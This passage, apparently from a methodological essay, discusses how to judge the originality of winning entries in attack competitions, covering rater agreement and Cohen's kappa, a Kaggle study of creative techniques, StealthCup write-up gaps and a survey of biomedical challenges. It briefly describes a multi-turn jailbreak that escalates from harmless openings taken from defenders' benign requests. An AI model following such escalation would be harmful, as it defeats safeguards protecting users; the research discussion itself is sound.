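2. Afterwards, divide each leading entry into components, along with a random sample of lower-ranked entries.
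3. Have at least two raters look for the closest earlier match to each component and assign one of the four grades.
4. Hide the teams' names and ranks from the raters, who might otherwise look harder for originality in a winning entry.
5. Publish how often the raters agreed before they discussed their differences.

One of the RedTWIZ attacks shows why a single rater isn't enough. It begins with a harmless request and becomes more harmful over five turns. Horal and colleagues cite an earlier paper for this gradual escalation. Their addition was to take the harmless openings from a set of ordinary requests that the organisers had given to defenders. Raters could reasonably disagree about whether that is a recombination or an engineering refinement that happened to suit the contest.

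The simple percentage of agreement is misleading when new components are rare. Suppose two raters examine 100 components and each marks ten as new, but only five of those are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds excellent. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Two raters who each marked ten components at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The raters agreed mostly on components that neither of them marked, and much less on which ones to mark.

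The largest similar attempt comes from ordinary data science contests. Qiu and colleagues took Kaggle scripts from 28 contests held between 2010 and 2021 and had a language model divide them into techniques and label each technique "mechanistic" or "creative". In doubtful cases, a technique counted as mechanistic if any data scientist who had the data but knew nothing about the competition would write that code as a default first move.

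Entrants used an average of 13.19 mechanistic techniques and 0.94 creative ones. Kaggle users with expert status for their shared code averaged 1.87 creative techniques, compared with 0.85 for everyone else. Each additional creative technique was associated with a score about 0.86 percentage points higher, and each additional mechanistic technique with a score about 0.05 points higher. These correlations cover only the roughly 3% of entries whose code was public. Leading Kaggle entrants tend to share less than others, so the sample may miss much of the best work.

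The averages make the labels look more reliable than they are. A stronger model rechecked the techniques the first model had called creative and agreed on 63.2% of them. It didn't recheck the mechanistic ones, so the check could remove false positives but not find creative techniques the first model had missed. If 5% of the mechanistic techniques were creative, the average would rise by 0.66, or 70%. Qiu and colleagues say that people also verified the labels.

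"Creative" is also a broader category than "new". In the study's worked example, the winner of a heart disease contest combined several models with ridge regression, a textbook method, after more flexible methods had overfitted. Qiu and colleagues count this as creative because it responded to the problem. Under the four grades it would not be a new method, since combining models this way is standard practice.

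The same example lists three creative decisions, including the choice of ridge regression, twice, under different stages of the work. The instructions for coding the scripts prevent this double counting by allowing each line of code to count only once. Raters coding attacks would need a similar rule, because dividing one new idea into three can make an entry look more original.

### What write-ups leave out

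Raters can classify only what entrants recorded. StealthCup required a write-up only for a team's final validated run, although teams could reset the network and start again. Kern and colleagues say this prevented them from analysing how techniques changed over earlier attempts. An attack that began as a published method and changed a little with each reset could look entirely original in the final write-up.

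The write-ups also omitted some of what the teams did. Kern and colleagues compared the contest with a US government advisory on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking group. The teams had used all 28 of the group's techniques that were possible on the network, but their write-ups mentioned only 19. The organisers found the other nine in logs and network recordings. Several were routine steps, such as listing the programs running on a machine. If entrants generally leave out steps that seem too ordinary to mention, their accounts will understate how much they reused.

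Kern and colleagues recommend requiring a structured, timestamped log of every action. In the first contest, they had decided against installing logging software on the teams' machines because it might have discouraged people. Organisers of model-attack contests can record every query more easily when the target runs on their own servers, but they would still miss whatever entrants tried on surrogate models elsewhere.

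### A survey of 80 contests

The closest thing to a systematic survey covers competitions in biomedical image analysis, where entrants build programs for tasks such as outlining tumours on scans. *Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2023) studied all 80 competitions held at two conferences in 2021. For 54 of them, organisers answered questions about scientific progress. They judged that 43% of the winning algorithms exceeded the state of the art and that the underlying problem was solved in 11% of cases.

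In the organisers' opinion, more than half of the winners did not improve on the best existing method. Several organisers also complained that the entries were too similar, with some scores differing only in the fourth decimal place. Of the participants who completed the survey, 42% developed their entry by reading the literature and then building on or modifying existing work, which was the most common approach.

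Tuning alone can beat the state of the art, so the 43% may include winners without a new idea. The organisers' answers are also opinions about their own contests, which they have some interest in presenting as productive.

There are other reasons the figure may not apply to attacks. Biomedical contests often concern established tasks with a published best method to beat. The organisers of the 2024 backdoor contest knew of no earlier method for their exact task, so "exceeding the state of the art" would have meant very little. In the 2021 white-box contest, public techniques came so close to the winning score that there was little room to exceed them.

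An attacker's results also depend on the defenders, who can study last year's winning attack and block it, whereas a tumour doesn't change in response to the program that looks for it. An attack may then beat the best published method only because defenders had prepared for that method. The biomedical entrants may also have had different motives, since only 16% said prize money was important to them, while 70% wanted to exchange knowledge.
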